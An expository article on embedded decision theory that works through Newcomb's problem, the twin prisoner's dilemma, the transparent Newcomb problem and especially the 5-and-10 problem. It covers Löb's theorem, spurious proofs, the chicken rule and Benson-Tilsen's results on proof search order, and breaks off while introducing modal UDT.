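# The 5-and-10 problem, the twin prisoner's dilemma and the transparent Newcomb problem as test cases for embedded decision theory

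## Decision theory for an agent that is part of its world

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose between acts, given its beliefs about the world and its preferences over outcomes. The standard theory suits an agent that evaluates a bet, a medical treatment or an investment from the outside. Embedded decision theory is the study of how the theory must change when the agent is part of the world it acts on. Such an agent might be a program that can read its own source code, and that other people can copy or run in advance to see what it will do. Three puzzles serve as test cases: the 5-and-10 problem, the twin prisoner's dilemma and the transparent Newcomb problem. Each can be stated in a few lines, and the 5-and-10 problem is just a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill.

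### Expected utility and the function behind it

The utility of an outcome is a number for how much the agent values it. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(a) = Σ P(s if a) × u(a, s)

Here a is an act, s runs over the possible states of the world, and u(a, s) is the utility of performing a in state s. An agent that follows the standard theory performs the act with the highest expected utility (EU).

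Most of the difficulty is in interpreting the word "if". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who decides not to study because the effort would be wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He is using dominance reasoning, in which one act dominates another if it does better in every state. His reasoning fails because studying changes the probability of passing. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* therefore requires the states in a decision table to be independent of the acts. It is hard to say what "independent" should mean.

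A shorter way to write the rule is argmax f(a), where f(a) is the value of act a and argmax picks the act with the greatest value. This requires a function f that returns a value for every act on the list, including those the agent will never perform. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate this assumption with two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He interacts with the game only through the screen and the controller, so for him it is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold every game he might be playing in his head and work out which presses score best, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game.

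Emmy is part of the world she is trying to improve, so her next action is one more fact about that world. She has no ready-made function that maps her actions to outcomes.

Alexei is a dualistic agent, which means he stands outside his world and connects to it only through fixed inputs and outputs. Emmy is an embedded agent, part of the world she reasons about and acts on. She is smaller than that world and made of the same stuff, has no clean boundary between her inputs and her thinking, and can reason about herself.

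The best-known theory of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simple ones more weight, and picks the acts with the highest expected reward. AIXI itself is uncomputable, so none of the environments it considers contains an AIXI. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines the most direct repair, which is to have the agent predict its own acts by the same rules as its observations. If an adversary picks the acts, the repaired predictor can fail to learn even a world that just repeats each act back to the agent. A version with rescaled probabilities does learn deterministic worlds. Whether the agent itself would ever choose acts that cause this failure is an open question.

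Emmy's trouble does not come from uncertainty about the world. A deterministic program in a deterministic world will perform exactly one act. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argued that any full account of good decisions must explain in what sense the program could have acted differently, and what the world would have been like if it had. They argued that the two standard theories do not explain this.

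### Causal and evidential decision theory

Those two theories differ over how to read "the probability of a state if the agent performs the act". MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write them so that the difference is easy to see. With D for the agent's decision, U for its utility and E for an expected value:

- Evidential decision theory (EDT): choose the act d that maximises E[U | D = d, observations].
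- Causal decision theory (CDT): choose the act d that maximises E[U | do(D = d), observations].

The vertical bar means "given that". An EDT agent considers how good it would expect the world to be if it learnt that it had done d, and performs the act that would be the best news. A CDT agent considers only what the act brings about. The do( ) operator, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, stands for an intervention. To model one, we draw the situation as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, cut every arrow leading into the node for the act, and set that node to d. The change then carries forward along the remaining arrows, while everything upstream of the act stays the same.

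Both definitions cause problems for an embedded agent. The conditional probability P(s | a) is P(s and a) divided by P(a), so it is undefined if the agent knows its own workings well enough to be certain that it will not perform a. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) build a theory of evidential agents whose hypotheses are whole "universes" with the agent inside. They avoid dividing by zero by assuming that the agent gives every possible history of acts and observations a nonzero probability, which they call a grain of uncertainty. CDT involves no such division, but it needs a diagram with a node for the act. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an accurate description of a computer contains a great many transistors and no single item that is "the agent's act".

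### Newcomb's problem

The two theories agree in most everyday choices but disagree when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. The standard example is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. One box holds $1,000, and a second holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent cannot see what is in the second box and may take both boxes or only the second. A predictor has already forecast the choice, and has put the million in the second box only if it forecast that the agent would take that box alone.

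| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick put no number on the predictor's reliability. MacDermott and colleagues make it 99%. Treating dollars as utility, an EDT agent then calculates:

- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000.
- Both boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000.

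It takes one box, which has a much higher expected payoff. The two expected payoffs are equal when the predictor's accuracy is 0.5005, so a predictor only slightly better than chance is enough to favor taking one box.

A CDT agent reasons that the million is either already in the box or not, and that nothing the agent does now can change the probability p that it is there. Taking one box is therefore worth 1,000,000p and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever p is. This is the same form of dominance argument that misled the student, but here the act has no causal influence on the state.

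Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), a column made up mostly of Nozick's reply to letters from *Scientific American* readers, reports that 89 of the first 148 letters favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both. Most of the rest held that the set-up was impossible or inconsistent. Nozick was not persuaded by the majority, and answered with a parallel case. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died young of a hereditary disease, and the gene for it also inclines its carriers to scholarship. The son would rather be an academic, but he becomes a baseball player, because choosing scholarship would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The son's choice changes what he should believe about who his father is, but not who his father is. One-boxers therefore need to explain why it is sensible to leave $1,000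 behind if the son's reasoning is absurd.

Nozick cautioned that a clear case does not settle a hard one merely by resembling it. These two cases differ in at least one way, since the predictor forecasts how the agent will decide, while the identity of the son's father did not depend on any prediction of the son's reasoning.

The dispute over whether to take one box or two remains unresolved after fifty years. Those who favour one box mostly argue that one-boxers end up rich. Causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality. Some grant, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a person who expects to face the problem should cultivate a disposition to take one box, but they still hold that taking one box is irrational when the time comes to choose.

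### Agents and worlds as programs

In Nozick's telling the predictor is a mysterious being, perhaps a graduate student from another planet. If the agent is a program, the mystery goes away, because anyone who has the program can run it. Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, wrote decision problems out as pairs of programs on this basis. In the notation used from here on, A() is the agent's program, which returns an act. U() is the world program, which describes the whole situation, runs A() one or more times and returns a payoff. (U without brackets remains the agent's utility.) Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, where act 1 is taking one box and act 2 is taking both, looks like this:

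```
U():
    if A() = 2 then second_box = 0
    else second_box = 1,000,000
    if A() = 2 then return second_box + 1,000
    else return second_box
```

A() runs twice, once in the predictor's forecast and once when the agent faces the boxes. The same program gives the same answer both times, so U() can return only 1,000,000 or 1,000, which rules out the other two cells of the table.

U() also takes no input. Once the text of A is fixed, U() has a single value, and the agent has no function f on which to try each act. This is the simplest form of Emmy's problem. Slepnev's agent instead looks for proofs of statements such as "if A() = 1 then U() = 1,000,000", then performs the act with the highest proved payoff. In Newcomb's problem the proofs are easy to find, and the agent takes one box.

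To search for such proofs, the agent needs the text of U, which includes A, so A has to contain a description of itself. It can do this by quining, a technique named after the philosopher W. V. Quine. A stores a template, which is the whole program with a gap where the template itself should stand. It then puts a quoted copy of the template into the gap, which produces the program's complete text. A cannot store its complete text directly, because adding the text would make the program longer and leave the copy out of date. Two programs can hold descriptions of each other by the same method.

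*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses the diagonal lemma, a result from logic, to define programs that refer to themselves. A simple example is CliqueBot, which *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes as a program that cooperates with an opponent only if the opponent's source code matches its own byte for byte. CliqueBot needs access to its own source code to make that comparison.

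An agent can have its own source code without knowing what it will do. If it began by running a complete copy of itself, it would never finish, because the copy would begin the same way. It has to reason about its code in another way, such as proof search.

### The three dilemmas

Alexei can take several things for granted without ever noticing that he does so. Each of the three dilemmas removes one of them.

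In the 5-and-10 problem, an agent that cares only about money must take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It can read its own source code and that of the world program, which returns 5 if A() = 5 and 10 if A() = 10. The problem drops the assumption that an agent does not know its own act while it is still deliberating. Nobody disputes that the agent should take the $10, but an apparently sensible agent that searches for proofs can take the $5 because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic.

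In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of one program each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect, and each knows that the other runs the same code. Each copy does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The agent can no longer assume that it is the only instance of itself. A CDT agent defects because its choice does not affect its twin's, while an EDT agent cooperates because its choice is strong evidence of what its twin will choose. An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) also cooperates, because it chooses the output it would want every instance of its decision procedure to give. Decision theorists still disagree about which theory is right.

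The transparent Newcomb problem keeps Newcomb's payoffs but makes both boxes transparent, so the agent sees whether the million is there before it chooses. The predictor has put the million in if and only if it forecast that the agent, on seeing it, would take that box alone. This violates the assumption that an agent's policy, its rule for what to do after each possible observation, affects the world only through its acts. In the original problem the agent learns nothing about the second box before choosing, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing an act. With transparent boxes, the second box may be empty because of what the agent would have done had it been full, even though the agent never gets to make that choice. CDT and EDT agents both take both boxes, since they can already see the contents and neither act can affect them or provide further evidence about them. An updateless agent,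 which chooses the policy with the highest value before any observation and then keeps to it, sees the million and takes only that box. Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to leave the $1,000.

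## The 5-and-10 problem: why a proof-searching agent can take the smaller bill

The 5-and-10 problem began as an example of faulty reasoning. In December 2011 Vladimir Nesov, who worked on decision theory on the discussion site LessWrong, described an agent choosing between $5 and $10 that starts by supposing it takes the $5. Because the agent knows that it maximises money, it infers that if it takes the $5, then $5 must be more than $10. It therefore takes the $5.

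The computer scientist Gary Drescher had described the same mistake two years earlier, in a comment that *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2009) discusses at length. Drescher's agent chooses among numbered acts, each worth its own number. It correctly works out that act 7 is worth 7. It then reasons that a utility maximiser with an option worth 7 would choose act 6 only if act 6 were worth at least 7, although act 6 is actually worth 6.

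Both conclusions follow from what the agents suppose, but the agents hold the wrong things fixed. Someone who wonders what taking the $5 would be like keeps the values of the bills the same and temporarily drops the belief that they always pick the best option. Nesov's agent keeps that belief about itself and lets the values of the bills change. Drescher meant his example to show that any account of "what if" has to specify what stays the same.

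Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that proof-searching agents have a related problem. Nesov and another contributor asked for a formal version, and in March 2012 Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2012), supplied one in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (UDT is updateless decision theory). After a December 2013 workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Fallenstein restated the formal version as the 5-and-10 problem in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*. Nesov had wanted to keep that name for the informal inference, in which the agent overrates the bill it is considering, but the name now also covers the formal version, in which the agent underrates the bill it does not take.

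### Certainty about one's own act

The simplest failure involves no proofs. An EDT agent that is certain it will take the $5 runs into the division by zero mentioned earlier, because the probability of any outcome, given that it takes the $10, is 0/0. It therefore has no value for the $10 to compare with the $5. Demski and Garrabrant point out that under standard Bayesian theory this happens to any agent that knows its own source code, because the theory assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, including what a given program returns. An agent with limited powers of deduction does not know every logical truth, but it gets the same 0/0 if it works out that its own program takes the $5.

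Slepnev's proof-searching agent never divides by anything, but it still has trouble with actions it doesn't take. A sentence such as "if A() = 10 then U() = 10" has a truth value whether or not A returns 10. In formal logic, "if X then Y", written X → Y, is false only when X is true and Y is false, so it is true whenever X is false. If the agent does not take the $10, every sentence that starts "if A() = 10" is therefore true, including "if A() = 10 then U() = 0".

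### The agent and its world

Demski and Garrabrant use the following pair of programs to show how this leads an agent to take the smaller bill. Each program can refer to the other by quining.

```
U():
    if A() = 10 then return 10
    if A() = 5 then return 5

A():
    spend a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form
        "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
        where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
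    if a proof turns up with x > y then return 5
    else return 10
```

The agent takes the $10 unless it can prove that the $5 is better. If its proof search is long enough, the agent finds such a proof and returns 5, even though U() is higher for the $10.

### Löb's theorem

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which can also express facts about programs and proofs. Write □S for "the system can prove S". Löb's theorem is that if the system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", then it can prove S. In symbols:

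□(□S → S) → □S

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove □S → S only for sentences S that it can prove anyway. This limit applies even to a sound system, where □S → S is true for every S because everything the system proves is true. If S is "0 = 1", then □S → S amounts to a claim that the system is consistent. A consistent system cannot prove "0 = 1", so it cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

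The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then S". Suppose that L is provable. Then the system proves "if L is provable, then S". It can also check the proof of L, so it proves that L is provable, and therefore proves S. We assumed that the system proves □S → S, so S follows. So if L is provable, then S, which is equivalent to L. The system can carry out this whole argument itself, so it proves L, and hence S.

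### How the agent comes to return 5

Let S be the sentence "(A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 0)". It has the form the agent searches for, with x = 5 and y = 0.

1. Suppose that S is provable.
2. Then the agent, if it searches for long enough, finds a proof with x > y.
3. The code of A() then makes it return 5, so A() = 5.
4. The code of U() makes it return 5 as well, so "A() = 5 → U() = 5" is true.
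5. Since A() = 5, the statement "A() = 10" is false, so "A() = 10 → U() = 0" is true.
6. Both halves of S are true. So if S is provable, S is true: □S → S.
7. Steps 1 to 6 use only the text of the two programs and elementary logic. The system can therefore go through them itself, and it proves □S → S.
8. By Löb's theorem, the system proves S.
9. The agent finds a proof of S and returns 5.

Strictly, if the search has a time limit, the argument requires a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Such versions exist, so the result holds for a long enough search.

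Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 would yield nothing, and that statement is true only because the agent takes the $5. The derivation doesn't assume its own conclusion, even though it seems circular. Step 1 is a supposition, and Löb's theorem allows the system to drop it.

### A valid proof and a bad decision

The agent has made no logical error. S is true, because the agent takes the $5 and the world program returns 5. The agent can also prove "A() = 10 → U() = 10", the sentence we wanted it to use. This does not contradict S. Together, the two sentences imply that if the agent took the $10, U() would be both 0 and 10, so they correctly imply that the agent does not take the $10.

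To choose well, the agent needs to know what it would get if it took the $10, and → does not express that. It would get 10, since U() is written to pay 10 to any program that returns 10. S only rules out the combination in which the agent takes the $10 and U() is something other than 0, and that combination never occurs because the agent never takes the $10.

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, illustrated how little such sentences mean. If an agent in a deterministic world performs one act, it is true that Santa would have appeared had it performed another. If the world is also computable, the agent can prove this. Slepnev complained that nobody could say exactly what separates a "silly" counterfactual of this kind from a serious one.

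Searching for longer does not help the agent, because it only makes the agent more likely to find the spurious proof. Experience does not help either, because an agent that always leaves the $10 on the table never observes what happens when it picks the bill up. In most settings, an agent with a false belief about an option might discover its mistake, but here the belief leads the agent to make the one choice under which the belief can never be wrong.

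The same thing can happen to an agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes an agent that relies on a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market in which traders bet on them. One trader starts with most of the money. It bets heavily that the agent will get 5 if it takes the $5 and very little if it takes the $10. The agent trusts the market and takes the $5. The trader's bet on the $5 was accurate, and its bet on the $10 is void because the agent didn't take the $10. The trader therefore loses nothing and can place the same bets in the next round. The argument shows that such an inductor exists, not that a typical one would behave this way, but that is enough to show that the problem can arise without Löb's theorem.

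### Defaults, satisficers and the order of the search

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" in writing their agent. It returns 5 when it finds a proof and 10 when it does not, and this asymmetry leads it to take the $5. Fallenstein calls this type of agent a meliorizer, meaning that it has a fallback act and departs from it only if it can prove that another act is better. This is a reasonable design, because a realistic agent can rarely find the best possible act, let alone prove that it is the best. But if the fallback is to take the $10, a spurious proof can make the agent take the $5 instead.

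A satisficer, which looks only for an act that is good enough, avoids this mistake. Suppose the agent will take a bill only if it has proved that doing so yields at least 7. If it took the $5 because of such a proof, "A() = 5" would be true and the payoff would be 5, so the proof's conclusion would be false, which is impossible in a sound system. Fallenstein argues that the satisficer needs to prove something only about the act it actually takes, and for that act the "if" part is true. A maximiser has to compare its act with others, so it relies on sentences whose "if" part is false.

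An agent without a default act can still choose badly if it searches for proofs in a bad order. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) studied agents that, for each act, check the possible payoffs in a fixed order and record the first one they can prove. They then perform the act with the highest recorded payoff. These agents have a halting oracle, an imaginary device that tells them whether a given sentence is provable, so their searches don't run forever.

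Suppose such an agent tries the payoff 5 first for the $5 bill and the payoff 0 first for the $10 bill. If "A() = 5" is provable, then it is provable that the agent does not take the $10, so every sentence of the form "A() = 10 → U() = y" is provable. Because the agent tries y = 0 first, it records 0 for the $10. It records 5 for the $5, so it takes the $5. Hence "A() = 5" is true if it is provable. This implication is itself provable, so by Löb's theorem "A() = 5" is provable, and the agent takes the $5. If the agent had tried y = 10 first for the $10 bill, it would have recorded 10 and taken the $10.

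This derivation works only if the agent knows something about its own search order. From "there is a proof that the $10 yields 0", it must infer "I will find that proof before I find a proof of any other payoff". Benson-Tilsen notes that this inference cannot always be available, since the agent could then prove in the same way that it takes the $10, and the system would contradict itself. He concludes that this kind of self-knowledge is dangerous. The agent with a default act does not need such self-knowledge, because any proof with x > y makes it return 5.

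### Searching for short proofs first

A natural remedy is to remove the default and have the agent look for short proofs first. It acts on the first proof it finds of a sentence that gives a payoff for each bill. This works in the plain 5-and-10 problem because it follows directly from two lines of code that U() returns 5 for the $5 and 10 for the $10, while the proof through Löb's theorem is longer.

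The remedy stops working when the world is harder to predict. Slepnev adds a long computation to the branch of the world program that pays 10, without changing the payoff. A genuine proof gets longer because it has to follow the computation to its end. A spurious proof stays about the same length, because it only has to show that the agent never enters that branch. If the computation is long enough, the spurious proof is shorter. Slepnev's agent in *A model of UDT without proof limits* solves Newcomb's problem and the symmetric prisoner's dilemma, but it also fails when spurious proofs are exponentially shorter than the intended ones.

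Slepnev considers a variant in which the long branch pays 0 instead of 10. The other act is then the best one, but the agent may still choose it because of the same spurious proof. The agent can therefore choose correctly without having a good reason for its choice.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a case that counts against using proof length to define which counterfactuals are genuine. Act 2 pays 5. Act 1 pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent performs act 1 only if it can prove, in Peano arithmetic, that act 1 pays 10. Since Peano arithmetic is consistent, we would say that act 1 pays 10.

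But Peano arithmetic has a short proof of "if the agent performs act 1, the payoff is 0". If the agent performs act 1, it must have found a proof that act 1 pays 10. Peano arithmetic can also prove that the agent performs act 1, by checking the agent's search. It therefore proves that the payoff is 10, and hence that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system proves its own consistency, and if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, act 1 pays 0. The correct payoff for act 1 is 10, but Peano arithmetic has no proof of this, so the agent performs act 2 and gets 5.

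### A valid proof from a malicious source

In the cases so far, the agent misleads itself. Slepnev's 2012 construction shows that someone else can deliberately mislead it while telling it only provable truths. The agent A receives a proof p as input. If p is a valid proof that some act is best, A performs that act. Otherwise, A solves the problem its own way. Act 1 pays 5 and any other act pays 10.

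A direct attempt to write this down fails, because the proof p would have to contain statements about A(p), and so would have to contain itself. Slepnev therefore introduces a program Q that generates the proof:

```
U():
    if A(Q()) = 1 then return 5
    else return 10

A(p):
    if p is a valid proof that, for some act a and payoff u,
            A(Q()) = a → U() = u, and A(Q()) ≠ a → U() ≤ u
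        then return a
    else choose in some other way
```

Q searches all possible proofs for a proof of one sentence, X: "if A(Q()) = 1 then U() = 5, and if A(Q()) ≠ 1 then U() ≤ 5". If X is provable, Q finds a proof and gives it to A, which checks that it is valid and performs act 1. The payoff is then 5, so the first half of X is true, and the second half is true because its condition is false. So if X is provable, X is true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves X. Q therefore finds a proof, and A performs the act that pays 5.

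In the discussion below the post, Nesov explained that Q is dangerous because it selects which proof the agent acts on. An ordinary proof search accepts any proof it finds, whereas Q skips the natural proofs and continues until it finds the spurious one. Nesov called this "motivated skepticism" and thought that a source like Q could make the agent do anything.

An agent can therefore make a bad decision even if every argument it receives is mathematically valid. An adversary can cause a bad search, but the long computation in the world program shows that one can also happen by accident. In Slepnev's example, the search starts with the acts likely to have shorter proofs, which seems a harmless way to save time.

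### Why a little uncertainty is not enough

No real agent is completely certain what it will do, because even if it knows its source code perfectly, its hardware can fail. Every act therefore has some positive probability, which seems to avoid the 0/0. This uncertainty might also seem to prevent spurious proofs, because the agent can no longer prove that it will not take the $10.

Demski and Garrabrant reply that an agent that is 95% confident it faces a 5-and-10 problem can often go through the usual derivation within that 95%. They add that even when the uncertainty gives every act an expected value, nothing ensures that the value is sensible.

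They illustrate the latter with an agent that is confident it almost always takes the path on the left. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and many other bad things would follow. The expected value of going right is therefore well defined and very low, so the agent goes left. But the value is low because of the damage, not because of the path itself, and a healthy agent that chose to go right would suffer no such damage. If the agent always goes left because of this reasoning, its choice is as baseless as taking the $5.

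A commenter on Slepnev's post proposed building in the uncertainty by giving the agent a tiny chance of changing its mind at random. Slepnev replied that this is difficult when the world contains more than one instance of the agent, as in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor runs a copy. If both instances share one source of randomness, whoever wrote the problem has in effect told the agent where its copies are. If each has its own source, the agent learns nothing about one instance from a random change in the other, and it still has to work out how the two are connected. Attempts to repair the agent often use either deliberate exploration, which is a version of this idea, or the chicken rule, under which the agent immediately performs any act it can prove it will not perform.

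### Why people take the $10 without trouble

The problem may seem limited to badly written programs, since people take the $10 even when they know in advance that they will.

Demski and Garrabrant agree that people have no trouble with this choice, and consider what happens when someone who is sure to take the $10 wonders about taking the $5. If that person thinks only of external consequences, they easily conclude that they would have $5. If they also think about themselves, they might conclude that they would have to be blind to do such a thing. This prediction is absurd but harmless, because it still makes the $5 look bad and they still take the $10. The formal agent makes an equally absurd prediction about the $10, so it takes the $5 and never finds out that it should have taken the $10. It is hard to imagine a person stuck in that position. Demski and Garrabrant take this as a sign that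 human decision-making involves something nobody has yet managed to formalize.

A related objection is that the right answer is obvious from the text of U(). An agent could replace A with a program that always returns 10, then with one that always returns 5, and compare the payoffs, which are 10 and 5. Benson-Tilsen grants that this comparison would value the options correctly when the payoff depends only on what the agent returns. But it assumes someone has already marked where the agent is in the world. We can do that easily because we wrote the problem and stand outside it, as Alexei stands outside his video game. An embedded agent sees only a world that contains it, perhaps more than once and perhaps in a form that is hard to recognise. Benson-Tilsen studies agents that reason about their own output because they might be able to deduce where their copies are without anyone pointing them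 out.

Demski and Garrabrant use the example because it removes every other source of difficulty. The agent knows everything about its world and only has to pick the larger sum, yet it is still unclear what "if I took the other one" should mean. They are not predicting that future machines will choose $5 over $10 by deducing too much about themselves.

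## Attempts to repair the 5-and-10 agent

Building an agent that takes the $10 doesn't require a full theory of what "if I took the other one" means. Most attempted repairs stop the agent from being sure of its own action, or at least from being misled by that knowledge. The causal repair lets the agent know what it will do, but has it ignore that knowledge when it compares the bills.

### The chicken rule

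If the agent can prove that taking the $10 yields nothing, it can also prove that it will not take the $10. In April 2011 Nesov found a way to exploit this connection, which he summed up as "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". The agent first checks whether it can prove that it will not perform some act. If it can, it performs that act at once. Slepnev called this playing chicken with the universe, after the game in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses.

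The agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* is built around this rule. It uses an oracle to check whether a sentence has a proof of any length in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic.

```
A():
    1. if the system proves A() ≠ a for some act a, return a
    2. for each act a, find a payoff u such that the system
       proves "A() = a → U() = u"; if some act has none, give up
    3. return the act with the highest payoff found in step 2
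```

Slepnev tried the agent on Newcomb's problem, using a world program equivalent to the one given earlier. Act 1 is taking one box, and act 2 is taking both. Two lemmas show that the agent takes one box.

The first lemma is that the system proves "A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000" and "A() = 2 → U() = 1,000". Both follow from the text of U(), whatever the code of A() is.

The second lemma is that the system proves no other payoff for either act. Suppose it proved "A() = 1 → U() = 42". It also proves that act 1 yields 1,000,000, and U() cannot return both numbers, so it proves A() ≠ 1. Step 1 then makes the agent return 1, so the system has proved something false, which a sound system never does. Step 2 therefore finds 1,000,000 for one box and 1,000 for both, and step 3 picks one box.

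The same argument works for the 5-and-10 problem. Suppose the system proved "A() = 10 → U() = 0". It also proves "A() = 10 → U() = 10", so it would prove that the agent does not take the $10, and the agent would respond by taking it. Löb's theorem needs finding the spurious proof to make its conclusion true, as it did without the chicken rule, but with the rule it would make the conclusion false.

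If the system is sound, step 1 works without ever being triggered, so the agent never has to do anything absurd. The system cannot prove the second lemma, though, because the lemma depends on the system's soundness.

Slepnev's earlier agents searched for proofs up to a fixed length. He disliked this limit because nothing in the world program determined its value. But without a limit, an agent might stop at a spurious proof before it reached a genuine one. The oracle and the chicken rule together make the limit unnecessary and guarantee that if the system proves that some act is best, the agent performs it.

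The guarantee does not cover worlds where some act has no provable payoff. Slepnev's instruction for such a world is to "break down and cry because the universe is unfair". These worlds often arise when different agents play against each other. Slepnev found the symmetric prisoner's dilemma easy, but said he had no way to approach games in which the players' payoffs differ.

### Which search orders are safe

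Benson-Tilsen studied agents that have an oracle but no explicit chicken rule. For each act, these agents go through a fixed list of payoffs and record the first one they can prove. He proved a theorem that predicts their choice using only each act's true payoff and the first payoff on its list.

The agent always records either the true payoff or the first one on the list, so the rest of the list makes no difference. The true payoff is always provable. If the agent records some other payoff, it can prove two different payoffs for the same act, and hence that it will not perform the act. Every payoff is then provable for that act, so the agent records whichever comes first on the list.

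In Benson-Tilsen's sense, act A dominates act B if A's true payoff and the first payoff tried for A are both higher than the first payoff tried for B. This differs from dominance in a decision table. When there are two acts, the agent takes the worse one exactly when it dominates the better one. When there are more, the agent takes the act that dominates every better act and that no worse act dominates. Benson-Tilsen calls this act safe and shows that there is always exactly one.

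Suppose the agent first tries a payoff of 5 for the $5 bill and a payoff of 0 for the $10 bill. The true payoff of the $5 and its first-tried payoff are both 5, which is more than 0, so the $5 dominates the $10 and the agent takes the $5. Now suppose the first entry on both lists is infinity, a symbol that ranks above every number. The $5 would need a true payoff above infinity to dominate the $10. Its true payoff is only 5, so the agent takes the $10.

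| First payoff tried for the $5 | First payoff tried for the $10 | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | $5 |
| 5 | 10 | $10 |
| 0 | 0 | depends on how it breaks ties |
| infinity | infinity | $10 |

The third row illustrates how fragile these agents are. Benson-Tilsen's agents break ties in favour of the act with the higher number. If both searches start at 0, the theorem implies that the agent takes the $5 if taking the $5 is act 2, and the $10 if taking the $5 is act 1.

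Starting every list with infinity amounts to playing chicken. If the agent proved that it would not perform some act, it would record infinity for that act and then perform an act with infinity on record. It would have proved that it does not perform the act it performs, so the system would be unsound. In a sound system, the agent never finds such a proof and records only true payoffs.

Benson-Tilsen also showed that no other order is reliable. Suppose an agent knows which acts are available and which payoffs are possible, but not which act yields what. Suppose also that act A has the lowest first-tried payoff, and that some possible payoff is higher. Another act, B, might yield that higher payoff. If it does, B dominates A, and the agent will never perform A, even if A would yield far more than any other act. The only orders that guarantee the best act start every list with infinity, or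 with the highest possible payoff if there is one. In the 5-and-10 problem, starting both lists at 10 is enough.

Benson-Tilsen's heading for this part of his paper, "Playing chicken is the only way to win", sounds broader than the result. The result covers agents that differ only in their search order, in worlds where the payoff depends only on the act, so it doesn't apply to agents that evaluate their options in some other way.

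### Objections to playing chicken

Benson-Tilsen himself was not satisfied with the rule, objecting that the agent seems to deliberately sabotage its self-knowledge. Knowing what one is about to do is usually useful, and it is odd that, to avoid finding out, an agent must threaten to act absurdly.

He also thought it unclear whether an agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code. Later work on self-modification helps only indirectly. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) prove, under several assumptions, that an updateless agent that reasons with probabilities never strictly prefers to modify itself. One assumption is that the payoff depends on how the agent behaves, not on whether self-modification produced the behaviour. In their more realistic theorem, each modification changes only one of the agent's responses, and the agent must be able to estimate how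 good its later choice will be before it knows what that choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

Their calculations also assume that the agent does not already know the details of its own policy. Otherwise it would be calculating the expected payoff of something it is certain it will not do. The chicken rule is a way to ensure this ignorance, so a theorem that assumes it cannot show that the agent would keep the rule.

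Benson-Tilsen's last objection concerns the rule's natural counterpart for probabilities, which is to perform any act that has probability 0. In a framework by Paul Christiano and colleagues that lets a probability distribution refer to itself, this might give the act only an infinitesimal probability, smaller than any positive fraction. Benson-Tilsen concluded that an agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs may have to severely limit its self-knowledge. He saw this as a reason to study agents that are uncertain about logic.

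### Agents written in provability logic

The explicit rule is unnecessary. In 2012, *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents* described a chicken-playing agent that was a formula rather than a program. Slepnev developed a version with no chicken step, which had circulated since 2014, and described it, again under his pseudonym, in the post *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (cousin_it, 2017). People call this agent modal UDT because provability logic is a modal logic, which is a logic with an operator such as "necessarily" or, here, "provably".

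The simplest agent of this kind is a single sentence A. It performs its act if A is true, and a second sentence O states that the outcome it wants comes about. The definition is:

A ↔ □(A → O)

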